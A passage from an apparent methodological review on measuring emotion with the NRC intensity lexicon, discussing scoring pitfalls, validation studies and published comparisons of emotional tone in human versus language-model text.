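When joy is the only positive emotion, all four texts have negative scores, and *Rautatie* scores slightly higher than *Arkielämää*. Adding trust makes all four scores positive and puts *Arkielämää* far above the rest. *Hurskas kurjuus* has the most anticipation words of the four, so adding anticipation moves it from last place to just above *Kauppa-Lopo*, even though many of those words probably express dread.

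The difference is therefore useful for comparing texts scored in the same way, but a difference of zero doesn't mark a neutral text. A study can conclude that model text is more positive than human text, but not that model text is positive. Likewise, a difference of 8.9 for *Hurskas kurjuus* doesn't show that the novel is mildly cheerful.

The difference between the positive and negative totals can also hide a shift toward neutral text, because equal losses of positive and negative emotion cancel out. Reporting the two totals separately makes the shift visible.

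### Unequal lists and words counted several times

Version 1 of the lexicon has 2,832 positive entries if only joy and trust count as positive, and 4,281 if anticipation and surprise also count. The four negative emotions have 5,640 entries, so a simple total would seem to tilt towards negative emotion with either grouping.

But word frequency can matter more than the number of entries. The Finnish lexicon also has more negative entries than positive ones, yet joy and trust together outscored the four negative emotions in all four works, so the words on the positive lists must occur more often.

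A short word list can still distort a result badly. The Finnish sadness list had 183 entries when Öhman first published it and 207 after it was edited for the novels, while the English list had 1,298. Öhman and Rossi found little sadness in *Rautatie*, which literary scholars have described as melancholic. They suggest that authors convey sadness indirectly, through winter landscapes and hungry birds. That may be true, but the short list is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Öhman had earlier scored the same novel with a Finnish association lexicon that had 1,059 sadness entries, and sadness made up a quarter of the matches for the four negative emotions. With the intensity lexicon, sadness made up 7% of the total intensity of those four emotions.

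Words on several lists cause a different problem, because a simple total adds every score a word has. "Money" counts twice if joy and trust are grouped as positive, and three times if anticipation is too. Counted three times, it adds 1.476 to the blunt passage's score, more than "outraged" subtracts. The overlap is large among negative emotions. In the Finnish lexicon, 71% of sadness words are also fear words, and Mohammad and Turney found that people tended to associate anger words with disgust as well. Many joy words are also trust words, but Öhman and Rossi found less overlap among positive emotions than among negative ones.

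Counting a word once for each list it appears on affects comparisons with models, even though the same lists apply to both sides. If a model replaces a word on the anger, disgust and fear lists with a word on the joy list alone, the negative total loses three scores and the positive total gains one. A reader of the totals would conclude that the model mainly removes negative emotion and adds only a little positive emotion. The falls in anger, disgust and fear might also look like three separate findings, although they all come from one substitution.

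Researchers can reduce these problems by averaging over the emotions in each group instead of adding them, so that four negative lists don't outweigh two positive ones. They can also count each word only once, for example by leaving out any emotion that the grouping ignores and then keeping the word's highest remaining score. *Transition to Adulthood* applied a similar rule to whole utterances, assigning each one to its highest-scoring emotion. The table shows the difference between positive and negative emotion in the two passages under each method.

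| Method | Blunt, anticipation left out | Mild, anticipation left out | Blunt, anticipation positive | Mild, anticipation positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple totals | −0.918 | −0.619 | −0.332 | −0.619 |
| Average per emotion | −0.007 | 0.065 | 0.040 | −0.081 |
| Each word counted once | −1.277 | −0.619 | −1.222 | −0.619 |

Averaging doesn't prevent the reversal, and it also makes the mild passage's score drop below zero when the positive group gains an emotion that the passage doesn't contain. Counting each word once prevents the reversal in this example, since the mild passage stays less negative under both groupings. However, this rule is weak because it compares a word's scores across lists, while best-worst scaling ranks words only within a list.

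Reporting all eight emotions separately avoids grouping them and lets readers form their own groups. But each of the eight comparisons could produce a false finding. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 34% if the emotions were independent. A stricter threshold for each emotion reduces that chance.

A separate valence lexicon solves both the grouping problem and the double counting, because each word has a single score from unpleasant to pleasant. The NRC valence, arousal and dominance lexicon now covers about 44,000 words, according to Mohammad's 2026 slides. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) used it to compare real therapy sessions with sessions written by language models. However, a valence score cannot distinguish a loss of anger from a loss of sadness. It can also miss a shift toward neutral language, since a text full of both "superb" and "horror"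 can have the same average valence as a bland one. The best plan is probably to use valence to check the direction of a difference and the eight emotion scores to identify which emotions account for it.

### Measuring range

To detect a narrowed range between texts, researchers usually compare standard deviations. If *k* texts have scores *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and their mean is *x̄*, the standard deviation is

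$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

The invented human texts that illustrated the three claims about muted emotion have unpleasant scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The narrowed set has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.08. The neutral shift subtracts 0.1 from every score, which lowers the mean but leaves the standard deviation at 0.18.

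Even when the standard deviation falls, the lower mean may fully explain it. If anger words occur at random in 500-word texts, averaging 10 per human text and 5 per model text, the standard deviation of the counts is close to the square root of the mean, which is 3.2 for the human texts and 2.2 for the model's. The model's spread is about 30% smaller only because anger words are rarer in its texts. Dividing the variance (the standard deviation squared) by the mean corrects for this. The result is about 1 for both groups here, and it would be lower for the model if its texts had become more alike for some other reason.

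Length has a similar effect. When texts are twice as long but have the same rate of anger words, the share of anger words varies about 30% less by chance. Models often write longer texts than people, so a study should cut the texts to the same length before comparing the spread of their scores. It should also give models and people the same prompts, or a difference in topics could be mistaken for a difference in emotional range.

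Measuring how emotion varies within a text requires a series of scores from that text. A program can score each sentence and take the standard deviation, but a single sentence often contains no words from the lexicon. *Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues* (Hipson and Mohammad, 2021) introduced utterance emotion dynamics, a set of measures that track how the emotion in a character's lines changes over time. The usual version, as described in *Tweet Emotion Dynamics* (2022), scores a window of 20 to 50 words, moves the window forward by one word and scores it again. The average of the window scores measures the amount of emotion, and their standard deviation measures its variability. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their words, so one strong word affects dozens of scores in a row. A short reply may also have too few words for this method.

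The same framework can separate low points from high points. It defines a text's "home base" as the range within one standard deviation of its average score. When the score leaves that range, the program records how far it goes before it returns. *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024) lists separate averages for the peaks above and below the home base, along with the speed of each departure and return. With valence as the score, these averages could test a more specific version of the claim about models, that their stories reach the same happy peaks as human ones but have shallower low points. If so, the average distance below the home base should be smaller in model-written stories than in human ones, and the average distance above it should be about the same.

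Entropy measures how evenly a text's emotion is spread over the eight categories. If *p*ₑ is the share of the text's total emotion score that belongs to emotion *e*, then

$$H=-\sum_{e} p_e\log_2 p_e$$

where emotions with a share of zero add nothing. The result is 0 bits when all the emotion belongs to one category, 1 bit when two categories share it equally, and 3 bits when all eight do. Because entropy depends only on shares, a nearly emotionless text can score close to 3 if its few emotion words are spread evenly. It therefore cannot detect a neutral shift on its own.

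Words on several lists also inflate entropy. The blunt passage has an entropy of 2.24 bits and the mild passage 1.54, but the difference comes from counting "money" more than once, not from a wider emotional range. If "money" counts once, as a joy word, both passages have an entropy of 1.54 bits.

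## How the lexicon can miss or invent an emotional difference

The intensity lexicon's word scores are highly repeatable, but comparing human and model writing also requires that the totals for whole texts match the emotion people find in them. Researchers can test this by comparing lexicon scores with other evidence of emotion, such as readers' ratings or a mood that an experimenter induced in the writer.

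### Tests against ratings and induced moods

The most direct test, described in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez, 2017), used 7,097 tweets. The researchers searched Twitter for words that convey anger, fear, joy or sadness, and annotators used best-worst scaling to judge how strongly each speaker felt the emotion. For each of eleven lexicons, the researchers combined the scores or counts of the matched words in every tweet, trained a regression model to predict the human ratings from those totals, and tested it on 3,142 new tweets. The table shows how well some of the predictions correlated with the ratings.

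| Word lists used | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association lexicon | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Intensity lexicon (four-emotion version) | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| NRC Hashtag Emotion Lexicon | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| All eleven lexicons together | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

With a correlation of 0.30, the intensity lexicon accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. All eleven lexicons together accounted for about 40%. The best single lexicon was built automatically from tweets with emotion hashtags, so matching the lexicon to the type of text seems to matter a lot. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez attribute the intensity lexicon's small lead over the association lexicon to its finer scores. But the intensity lexicon also includes Twitter words that the association lexicon lacks, and the test can't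 separate the effects of these two advantages.

The low figure partly reflects the test's design. About 85% of the tweets contained one of the search words, so the task was mostly ranking emotional tweets by strength. Comparing human and model text also involves telling emotional text from neutral text, which a word list probably does better than ranking. In addition, tweets are so short that only a few of their words can match the lexicon.

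*Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (Kleinberg, 2020) tested word lists against moods instead of ratings. Each of the 517 participants watched a two-minute video, either the death of Simba's father in *The Lion King*, a cheerful song from the same film, or a documentary about magnets. They then described their feelings in about 120 words on average. Kleinberg scored the texts with six word lists, including an NRC list and the Tone measure from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial program with expert-compiled word lists.

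The happy and sad groups differed by 0.39 standard deviations on the NRC list, the smallest difference of the six, and by 0.99 on LIWC Tone. If one text is picked at random from each group, the happy writer gets the higher score about 60% of the time with the NRC list and about 74% of the time with LIWC Tone. But Kleinberg used only the positive and negative terms of the association lexicon, so the result doesn't directly test the intensity lexicon. The result also concerns how writers felt, and a sad person can write a cheerful paragraph. Even LIWC Tone explained only 31% of the variation in self-reported happiness.

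Readers' ratings of longer texts are better suited to a study of emotional tone. In *HEART-felt Narratives*, Shen, Mire and colleagues (2024) had two experts rate 50 personal stories, then compared the ratings with output from LIWC and two language models.

| Correlation with the experts' ratings | LIWC | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic tone | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Vividness of emotions | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
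| Narrator's vulnerability | −0.07 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

With so few stories, the language models' advantage was statistically significant only for vulnerability. Vulnerability depends on what a narrator reveals, which a word list captures poorly.

Word lists can also overcount emotion. In *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, human coders marked 1.8% of the words in survivors' texts as emotional, while three versions of LIWC marked between 4.8% and 6.1%. For positive emotion, the coders marked 0.9% and LIWC marked 3.2% to 4.1%. Overcounting need not distort a comparison if it affects both sides equally. But all of these tests used human writing, so they don't measure the error rate for text from language models.

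### Sentences that a word list misreads

The invented sentences below each show a different kind of error. The scores are for known entries, and the full lexicon may add others.

| Source of the error | Sentence | Lexicon score | Likely impression on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | I was never outraged, and I don't hate him. | anger 0.964 + 0.828 | calm |
| Word sense | She's mad about opera. | some anger | enthusiasm |
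| Topic word | The council published its pandemic report on Tuesday. | fear 0.664 | little emotion |
| Irony | Superb, they've cancelled the last train again. | some joy | annoyance |
| Emotion shown through action | She read the letter twice, put it in the stove and went to bed without eating. | probably none | distress |
| Odd entry | After years of tribulation, the family left the island. | joy 0.328 | hardship |

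A program can reduce the negation error by checking for "not" or "never" shortly before a match. Ignoring the negated word is safer than reversing its score, since someone who isn't outraged isn't necessarily happy. Words like "may" also matter, and Mohammad points out in a survey of sentiment analysis that "may be good", "was good" and "was not good" all need different treatment.

The survey also illustrates the problem of word sense by contrasting a mother who hugs her daughter with a pipeline that "hugged the state border". Names cause a similar error in fiction. Mohammad (2022), in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons*, gives the example of "harry", a negative word that shouldn't count when it is somebody's name. Converting text to lower case, a standard step before the lookup, makes the name and the verb identical. If a model's stories reuse a few names, such as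 Grace or Hope, one wrong match could recur hundreds of times.

The topic sentence about a pandemic scores higher for fear than "I felt stressed all week" because "pandemic" has a higher fear score than "stressed" (0.531). The scores reflect how strongly people associate each word with fear, so "pandemic" counts toward the fear score even in a calm report.

Irony can affect a writer's whole work. Öhman and Rossi found that the Finnish author Maria Jotuni uses many positive emotion words ironically, and that "love" in her books usually signals a lack of love. Scoring words by intensity doesn't solve this, because the stronger an ironic word is, the further off its score will be.

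Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, tells users to expect a small number of clearly wrong entries. On the joy list, "tribulation" is too rare to matter much, but "complement" is more of a worry because it is common in formal prose. Some researchers drop low-scoring entries, which may contain more mistakes. A cut-off at 0.33 would remove "tribulation" but also "healing", and it would keep "complement", which scores 0.647.

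### What averaging can fix

Researchers still use word lists despite these errors. Mohammad argues that they are inexpensive, need little programming and are easy to interpret, since anyone can look up which words produced a score. A classifier may be more accurate on a single sentence, but its output depends on its training data, and suitable labelled data may not exist for the texts under study.

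Word lists also work much better on groups of texts than on single ones. Teodorescu and Mohammad (2023), in *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages*, used the NRC valence lexicon to score texts that people had rated, such as tweets and film reviews. They sorted each dataset from most negative to most positive, averaged the lexicon scores over a sliding window, and compared the results with the human ratings averaged the same way. With 50 texts per window, many correlations on the English datasets were above 0.9, and with 100 or more they were higher still. In a simulation, a classifier that labelled only 60% of tweets correctly came close to a correlation of 1 when the windows were large.

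These results are for valence, and averages for anger or trust may be less accurate. Sorting the texts also made the task easier, because the window averages then ranged from very negative to very positive. Human and model replies to the same prompts may differ by much less.

Because of these strengths and weaknesses, Mohammad advises researchers in *Practical and Ethical Considerations* to compare groups of texts instead of interpreting one group's score alone, to use hundreds of texts or more, and never to infer the emotion of a single sentence from its words. They should also check the most frequent matched words and remove unsuitable ones. When reporting results, they should write that "the use of anger words grew by 20%", not that "anger grew by 20%". By the same rule, a study that finds 40% fewer anger words in model text hasn't shown that the text is 40% less angry.

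Averaging works because random errors cancel out. If one text's negation adds false anger and another's irony hides real anger, the mean over many texts may still be about right. Errors that consistently affect one source more than the other don't cancel. The measured gap between human and model text is

$$\bar{x}_{H}-\bar{x}_{M}=\Delta+(b_H-b_M)+\text{noise}$$

where Δ is the real difference in emotional tone, and *b*_H and *b*_M are the lexicon's average errors on human and model text. Only the noise shrinks as the sample grows.

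Many studies of model text use very large samples, so a tiny p-value doesn't rule out a measurement error. Suppose, hypothetically, that scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the lexicon overstates human anger by 0.003 relative to the model's. With 100 texts from each source, the standard error of the gap is about 0.0028, so the false difference could easily be mistaken for random variation. With 10,000 texts from each, the standard error falls to about 0.00028, and the false difference is more than ten times the standard error.

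### Errors that differ between human and model text

*Two is better than one* shows how a word list can treat two groups of writers differently. The study scored nearly 5 million tweets by 3,573 people to test whether positive emotion increases with age. It dropped sharply after 50 when measured with LIWC, but kept rising until 65 and then levelled off when measured with the association lexicon. Most of the disagreement came from political vocabulary. Older people tweeted more about politics, and the association lexicon counts words such as "president", "vote" and "justice" as positive. Averaging over millions of tweets didn't remove the error, because it was tied to age.

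That study compared younger and older people. For human and model text, we mostly have to infer the direction of each error, and several errors could occur at once.

**Slang and misspellings.** The lexicon includes words from Twitter, but it can't include every spelling of "furious" or slang that became common after 2017. If people use more of this language than models do, the lexicon will miss more of the emotion in human text and understate any loss of anger in model text. Its Twitter words might also be skewed towards joy, since the joy list grew the most when Mohammad expanded the vocabulary. That would make informal human writing look more cheerful and hide part of any positive shift in model text.

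There is some evidence that informal markers convey intensity. In *Emotion Intensities in Tweets*, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) removed an emotion hashtag, such as #angry, from the end of 282 tweets in the anger set and had annotators rate both versions. The average anger rating fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and it fell in 77% of the pairs. A study that strips out hashtags before scoring therefore removes real emotion, probably more from human posts than from a model's prose, which again understates the loss of anger.

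Formal writing contains more words like "health", "support" and "complement", which may match the joy or trust lists without making a text sound warm. If the model writes more formally, these matches would exaggerate a positive shift and hide a shift toward a neutral tone. Political words in the age study had a similar measured effect, though with a different lexicon.

Models don't always write more formally than people. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) compared human text with text from six models using the Gunning Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. The human text averaged 9.8, while DeepSeek's averaged 3.6. In a comparison like this, the bias from formal vocabulary would favour the human text, so researchers need to check which way the bias runs in their own texts.

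**Length.** Dividing a total by the number of words keeps texts from scoring higher just because they are longer, but it can make a long text seem less emotional than it is. One "outraged" contributes 0.048 per word to a 20-word complaint and only 0.005 to a 200-word reply that goes on to list the customer's options, though a reader might find the opening of both equally angry. If models surround emotional sentences with more explanation, the score per word overstates the loss of both anger and joy. This is an inference, but it is easy to test by scoring only the first 100 words of every text.

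**Emotions named or implied.** A passage saying that a character "felt a wave of sadness" scores for sadness, but one in which the character stops answering the phone probably doesn't. If models name emotions where human authors imply them, the lexicon will understate how much the models mute negative emotion.

Assistants also name unpleasant feelings while comforting people. "It's understandable that you feel guilty and isolated" adds 1.297 to the sadness total, although its tone is kind. *Words matter*, a study of how AI systems communicate, similarly notes that a compassionate description of grief can have a negative sentiment score. This error also makes model text look more negative than it sounds.

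Most of these errors would hide a real drop in anger or sadness rather than create a false one, at least when the human texts are informal. The main exception is that longer replies can create a false drop by diluting the emotion words. A rise in joy and trust is easier to explain as a side effect of vocabulary. If this reasoning is right, finding fewer anger words in model text is more reliable evidence of an emotional difference than finding more trust words.

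### Checks that separate an artefact from an effect

The easiest protection is to compare texts matched for genre as well as prompt and length. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) used the association lexicon to compare Reddit posts by disabled people with self-descriptions that language models wrote for people with disabilities. Reddit posts and self-descriptions written on request have different purposes, so a difference in emotion words may reflect the genre as well as the author. The study also divided each emotion's count by the number of emotion words in the post rather than by its total number of words. Like entropy, this measure captures only the mix of emotions, so it can't detect a shift toward neutral language.

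Researchers should also list the words that produce the gap. The contribution of a word *w* to the difference in emotion *e* is

$$c_e(w)=I_e(w)\times\big(f_M(w)-f_H(w)\big)$$

where *I*ₑ(*w*) is the word's score and *f* is how often it occurs per 10,000 words of model or human text. Adding up the contributions gives the whole difference in the sum per 10,000 words. The frequencies in this example are invented:

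| Word | Anger score | Human frequency | Model frequency | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate | 0.828 | 6 | 1 | −4.14 |
| brutality | 0.959 | 2 | 0 | −1.92 |
| cheat | 0.630 | 3 | 3 | 0.00 |
| suspicious | 0.484 | 1 | 2 | +0.48 |
| Total | | | | −5.57 |

Most of the fall comes from "hate", which fits the claim that the model writes less angrily. But "brutality" accounts for about a third of it, and if every use comes from two human essays about police violence, that part of the gap reflects a difference in topic. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) traced emotion through whole books and used charts of this kind, called word shift graphs, to show which words contributed to a difference. It scored windows of 10,000 words, far more than a typical assistant reply contains.

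After seeing the list of contributions, a researcher may want to remove topic words and score the texts again. *Two is better than one* removed 187 positive words and 22 negative ones from the association lexicon, and the lexicon's curve for positive emotion then looked much like LIWC's. But the words had been chosen because their use went with lower scores on the matching LIWC measure, so removing them was likely to bring the two lexicons closer together whichever one was right. For human and model text, it would be better to choose which words to remove before scoring, for example every lexicon word that appears in the prompts. If the gap between the two kinds of text remains after the removal, those words didn't cause it.

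Researchers can improve the lexicon's fit by adding words as well as removing them. Öhman and Rossi searched the 2,000 most common words in the Finnish novels they studied for emotional words that the lexicon lacked. They added words such as "cold", "holy" and "dark", and gave each the scores of the word closest to it in use. When comparing human and model writing, researchers should look for missing words in both sets of texts, because adding only the words that people use would create a new bias.

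A second instrument helps most when it has different weaknesses. The NRC valence lexicon can check the direction of a shift, but it has the same problems with irony and negation as the intensity lexicon. A classifier uses context, though it may fail on text unlike its training data. In Kleinberg's experiment, three kinds of classifier trained on film reviews were no better than the best word lists at telling happy writers from sad ones.

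Language models are a promising alternative. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's ratings of a set of images correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, with similar results for words. However, twenty runs of the model agreed with each other more than people did, so running the same model many times makes its ratings look more certain without adding the variety of a group of readers. A study should also avoid using a model to rate text that the model wrote.

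Human ratings are the most convincing check because they can measure the bias directly. Readers who don't know the source rate a sample of human and model texts for anger, fear and other emotions. The researcher then compares the lexicon scores of human and model texts that readers found equally angry. If the scores differ consistently, the lexicon treats the two sources differently, and the size of the difference estimates *b*_H − *b*_M. Each text needs several readers because individual judgements can vary widely. When two experts rated personal stories for Shen and colleagues, their ratings correlated at 0.72 on optimistic tone but at only 0.32 on how vivid the emotions were.

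## Emotion in new text: human and model writing compared

Most published comparisons of emotional tone in human and model writing use emotion classifiers, LIWC or general sentiment tools. *Modeling Protagonist Emotions for Emotion-Aware Storytelling* (2020) used the intensity lexicon to study models that write stories around a set sequence of emotions. It identified emotional wording in the stories by looking for words that score above 0.5 for each emotion. It used the results to rank the models against each other, so they don't show how far any model differs from a human author. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* compared model text with human text, but it used the association lexicon and two different genres.

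The results in this section are therefore mostly classifier labels and sentiment scores. A 10% fall in one of these measures does not necessarily mean a 10% fall in scores from the intensity lexicon. The newest models tested date from spring 2025.

### News

*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) is an early comparison that reports a separate figure for each emotion. It uses 13,371 New York Times articles published between October 2023 and January 2024, after the release of every model in the study, so the articles could not have been in any model's training data. Each model received a headline and the first three words of the article's lead paragraph, then continued the text for up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The six models were all base models, comprising four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA, Falcon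 7B and Mistral 7B. An emotion classifier labeled each paragraph as one of Ekman's six emotions or as neutral.

| Label | Human | Average of the six models | Range across models | Relative change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 8.0% | 7.2% | 6.1–7.7% | −11% |
| Disgust | 9.4% | 7.7% | 7.2–8.3% | −18% |
| Fear | 10.8% | 8.7% | 8.3–9.3% | −19% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 9.4% | 8.8–9.7% | +10% |
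| Joy | 8.3% | 9.2% | 8.5–9.8% | +10% |
| Surprise | 2.9% | 3.2% | 2.7–3.5% | +12% |
| Neutral | 52.2% | 54.6% | 53.7–56.6% | +5% |

Anger, disgust and fear together fell from 28.2% of paragraphs to 23.6%. The neutral label rose by 2.5 percentage points, sadness and joy by about 0.9 each, and surprise by 0.3. The shift is therefore mainly toward neutral wording, which accounts for more than half of the drop, with a small shift toward positive emotion.

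Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues report no significance test for these labels. With about 13,000 paragraphs from each source, chance alone would typically move the difference between two shares of this size by around 0.4 points. Fear fell by at least 1.5 points in every model and disgust by at least 1.0, so both drops look too large to be due to chance. The evidence on anger is weaker, since LLaMA 13B was only 0.3 points below the human figure. In their results, they call the amount of angry text roughly equal, but they conclude that the models express less anger as well as less fear. Terčon and Dobrovoljc repeat that conclusion in their survey.

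The journalists also had the advantage of knowing the whole story when they wrote their lead paragraphs, while the models had only a headline and three words. A model that isn't given a flood's death toll has to invent a number or write something vaguer, and vaguer text may well sound less frightening. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and explain that paying people to write paragraphs from headlines alone would have cost too much.

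They suggest that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data may explain part of the gap. Preference training can't explain it, because none of the six models had received any.

### Social media

*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested four tuned assistants on posts about climate change: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used 12,200 posts from Twitter and 10,900 from Reddit, sampled evenly by month so that no single event would dominate. In one task, the prompt told the model to imagine it was the author and expand the post. In the other, the model received the post with no instructions and replied as a chatbot would. The paper used the same classifier as the news study.

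Gemma's answers on Reddit show a neutral shift most clearly. For each of the six emotions, more than half of the posts with that label received a neutral answer. Gemma kept more of the emotion when it continued a post as the author:

| Label of the Reddit post | Continuations by Gemma with the same label |
|---|---|
| Fear | 38% |
| Anger | 34% |
| Disgust | 22% |
| Sadness | 13% |
| Joy | 10% |
| Surprise | 1% |

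Many of the other continuations became neutral, but a sizeable share became angry, whatever the post's emotion. Some of Gemma's answers also became angry, including 21% of those to disgusted posts. Claude and Llama 3.3 also leaned towards neutral text, and some negative posts led to joyful or surprised text. Xu and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a moderation of negative emotion.

The study compares model answers with the original posts, which are a poor match for them. Someone who replies to a furious post about carbon taxes may well be calmer than the person who wrote it, and the study has no human replies to check this against. Continuations have a milder version of the same problem. If a researcher selects posts that a classifier labels angry, some will have been labeled that way by a narrow margin or by mistake, and a second text by the same author would often get a different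 label.

The tests for individual emotions are also hard to trust. The table compares each model's continuations and answers with the original posts, for seven labels on each platform. All seven rows of results for Reddit reappear for Twitter, with the same directions and significance levels but under different labels. For example, the row for anger on Reddit, where all eight comparisons show a significant fall, is identical to the row for disgust on Twitter. Two separate datasets would not produce this by chance, so the results for at least one platform are probably mislabelled or copied. The paper's text is also inconsistent about anger and fear, which are lower than in the human posts according to the results section but increased in most cases according to the discussion.

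A simpler test in the same study, which doesn't use the table, checks for each label whether the nine groups of text (the posts and the eight sets of model output) differ by more than the variation inside each group would suggest. The differences were largest for neutral and next largest for anger on both platforms, and smallest for sadness. That fits the news result, in which anger, disgust and fear declined and sadness didn't, although this test doesn't show the direction of the differences.

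Xu and colleagues also treat the classifier's probability for an emotion as the emotion's intensity, but a classifier can be almost certain that a text expresses mild annoyance. A lower probability of anger may therefore mean that the anger is harder to recognise rather than weaker.

### Websites

Both of those studies made models write for an experiment. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied published web pages instead. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and kept the longest paragraph of each page if it was in English and had at least 100 words. They used Pangram v3, a commercial AI-text detector, to classify the paragraphs as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated. By mid-2025, it classified roughly 35% of new websites as AI-assisted or AI-generated.

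A sentiment classifier trained on tweets assigned negative, neutral and positive probabilities to each text, using up to 500 characters. The average positive probability was 0.704 for AI-generated and AI-assisted pages, and 0.340 for the rest. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, negative and neutral together must average about 0.30 for the AI pages and 0.66 for the rest. This large shift toward positive leaves little room for a shift toward neutral. The scores don't show whether anger, fear or sadness accounts for the difference.

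The size of the gap depends on the detector's accuracy. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Pangram perfectly separated human from model text in samples longer than 50 words, though the tests used only 20 samples of each kind per length range. It failed to detect text from two older base models, so the "AI" group probably consists almost entirely of text by tuned assistants. If Pangram also mislabels some cheerful, brochure-like human writing as AI text, those positive pages move into the AI group and widen the gap.

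A bigger concern is that the pages were not matched by topic or purpose. Businesses may use AI for product descriptions far more than angry customers use it for complaints, and product descriptions are positive whoever writes them. This could be why the positive score doubled here while joy rose by only a tenth in the news study, which compared generated and human paragraphs under the same headlines.

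Dolezal and colleagues also found that months with more AI text had more positive pages, with a correlation of 0.56 over the 33 months. Since AI text became more common throughout the period, any other steady change in what people publish online could produce a similar correlation. In a survey for the same study, 72% of American adults leaned towards agreeing that online writing feels "increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful" as AI content spreads. The statement already included the link to AI, so agreement with it is weak evidence that readers had noticed the change themselves.

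### Simulated conversations

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* put copies of a model in a chatroom, gave each copy a social role, and had them take turns discussing a shared topic. The eight models tested were GPT-4o, o3 and an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, three versions of Meta's Llama, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They produced 178,824 utterances in 4,400 conversations. The study compared these with 319,816 human utterances from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two collections of conversations between paid crowd workers. It scored each utterance with VADER, a sentiment tool that combines a word list with rules for features such as negation.

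The models' utterances were significantly more positive on average than people's, except for those of o3, which did not differ significantly from TopicalChat (p = 0.971). DeepSeek-Reasoner, the other model built for step-by-step reasoning, was also significantly less positive than the six non-reasoning models, but still more positive than people.

In LIWC counts from the same conversations, models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did, which is consistent with a positive shift. But people also used more emotion words overall and more informal language. If models sound more positive while using fewer emotion words, their drop in negative words is probably larger than their rise in positive ones, so the conversations seem to contain both a positive and a neutral shift.

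The study also describes a loss of emotional variability, but its sentiment tests compare only averages. It has stronger evidence for an increase in similarity between utterances, but that similarity concerns topic more than emotion. In a further test with Llama 3.1 (8B), conversations became more positive as the group grew beyond five participants. One possible reason is that each polite turn becomes part of the prompt for the next.

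The human baseline probably makes the gap look smaller than it would with other human text, because crowd workers paid to chat with a stranger have good reasons to be pleasant. The difference in topics should also shrink the gap, since 30 of the 50 topics given to the models were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. Turn length, however, could widen it. The models were prompted to write two or three sentences per turn, and VADER adds up the scores of the words before converting the total to its final scale, so a longer friendly turn scores higher than a short one. If the crowd workers wrote shorter turns, some of the difference comes from length.

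### Texts written to express a given emotion

A model might write mildly by default but still write angry text when asked. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* tested this in English with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Medium, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Jais, a model designed for Arabic. Each model wrote 1,000 tweets for each of ten categories, including anger, fear, sadness and irony. The tweets were about as long as the human examples. LIWC's Tone measure runs from 1 to 99, with higher scores for more positive text.

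| Requested emotion | Human Tone | Model Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.00 | GPT-4o 93.14, DeepSeek 94.25 |
| Fear | 1.00 | GPT-4o 30.58, Gemini 39.14 |
| Sadness | 1.00 | Jais 3.45, DeepSeek 96.42 |
| Disgust | 16.76 | Gemini 1.16, Mistral 1.00 |
| Anticipation | 48.85 | GPT-4o 24.65, Gemini 99.00 |
| Surprise | 59.22 | GPT-4o 49.51, Jais 94.10 |
| Joy | 91.90 | GPT-4o 96.76, Mistral 99.00 |

GPT-4o's angry tweets scored about as positive as people's joyful ones, and the simplest explanation may be the prompt. The model had to convey the emotion implicitly, without using its name or direct synonyms. An invented tweet that follows those rules might read: "Love that my landlord picked the coldest night of the year to upgrade the boiler." A reader would recognize the anger, but a score based on a word list would count "love" as positive. The human writers had no such restriction, so the table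 partly compares people who named an emotion with models that weren't allowed to.

For disgust, by contrast, both models' texts were more negative than the human texts. But the human baseline for disgust is doubtful because the origin of those examples is unclear. The study's summary of its human datasets lists labels such as rage, fear, sadness and surprise, but not disgust, anticipation or trust. The study printed Tone scores only for models that were especially far from or close to the human score, so readers can't calculate an average across models from the table.

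The paper's classifier experiment is more informative. A classifier trained on the human texts reached an F1 score of 0.77 on other human texts but only 0.18 on the models' tweets. (F1 combines how many texts of a category a classifier finds with how many of its guesses are right, and 1 is perfect.) A classifier trained on model tweets scored 0.77 on model text and 0.21 on human text. The models expressed the requested emotions consistently, but with different cues from the people in the datasets.

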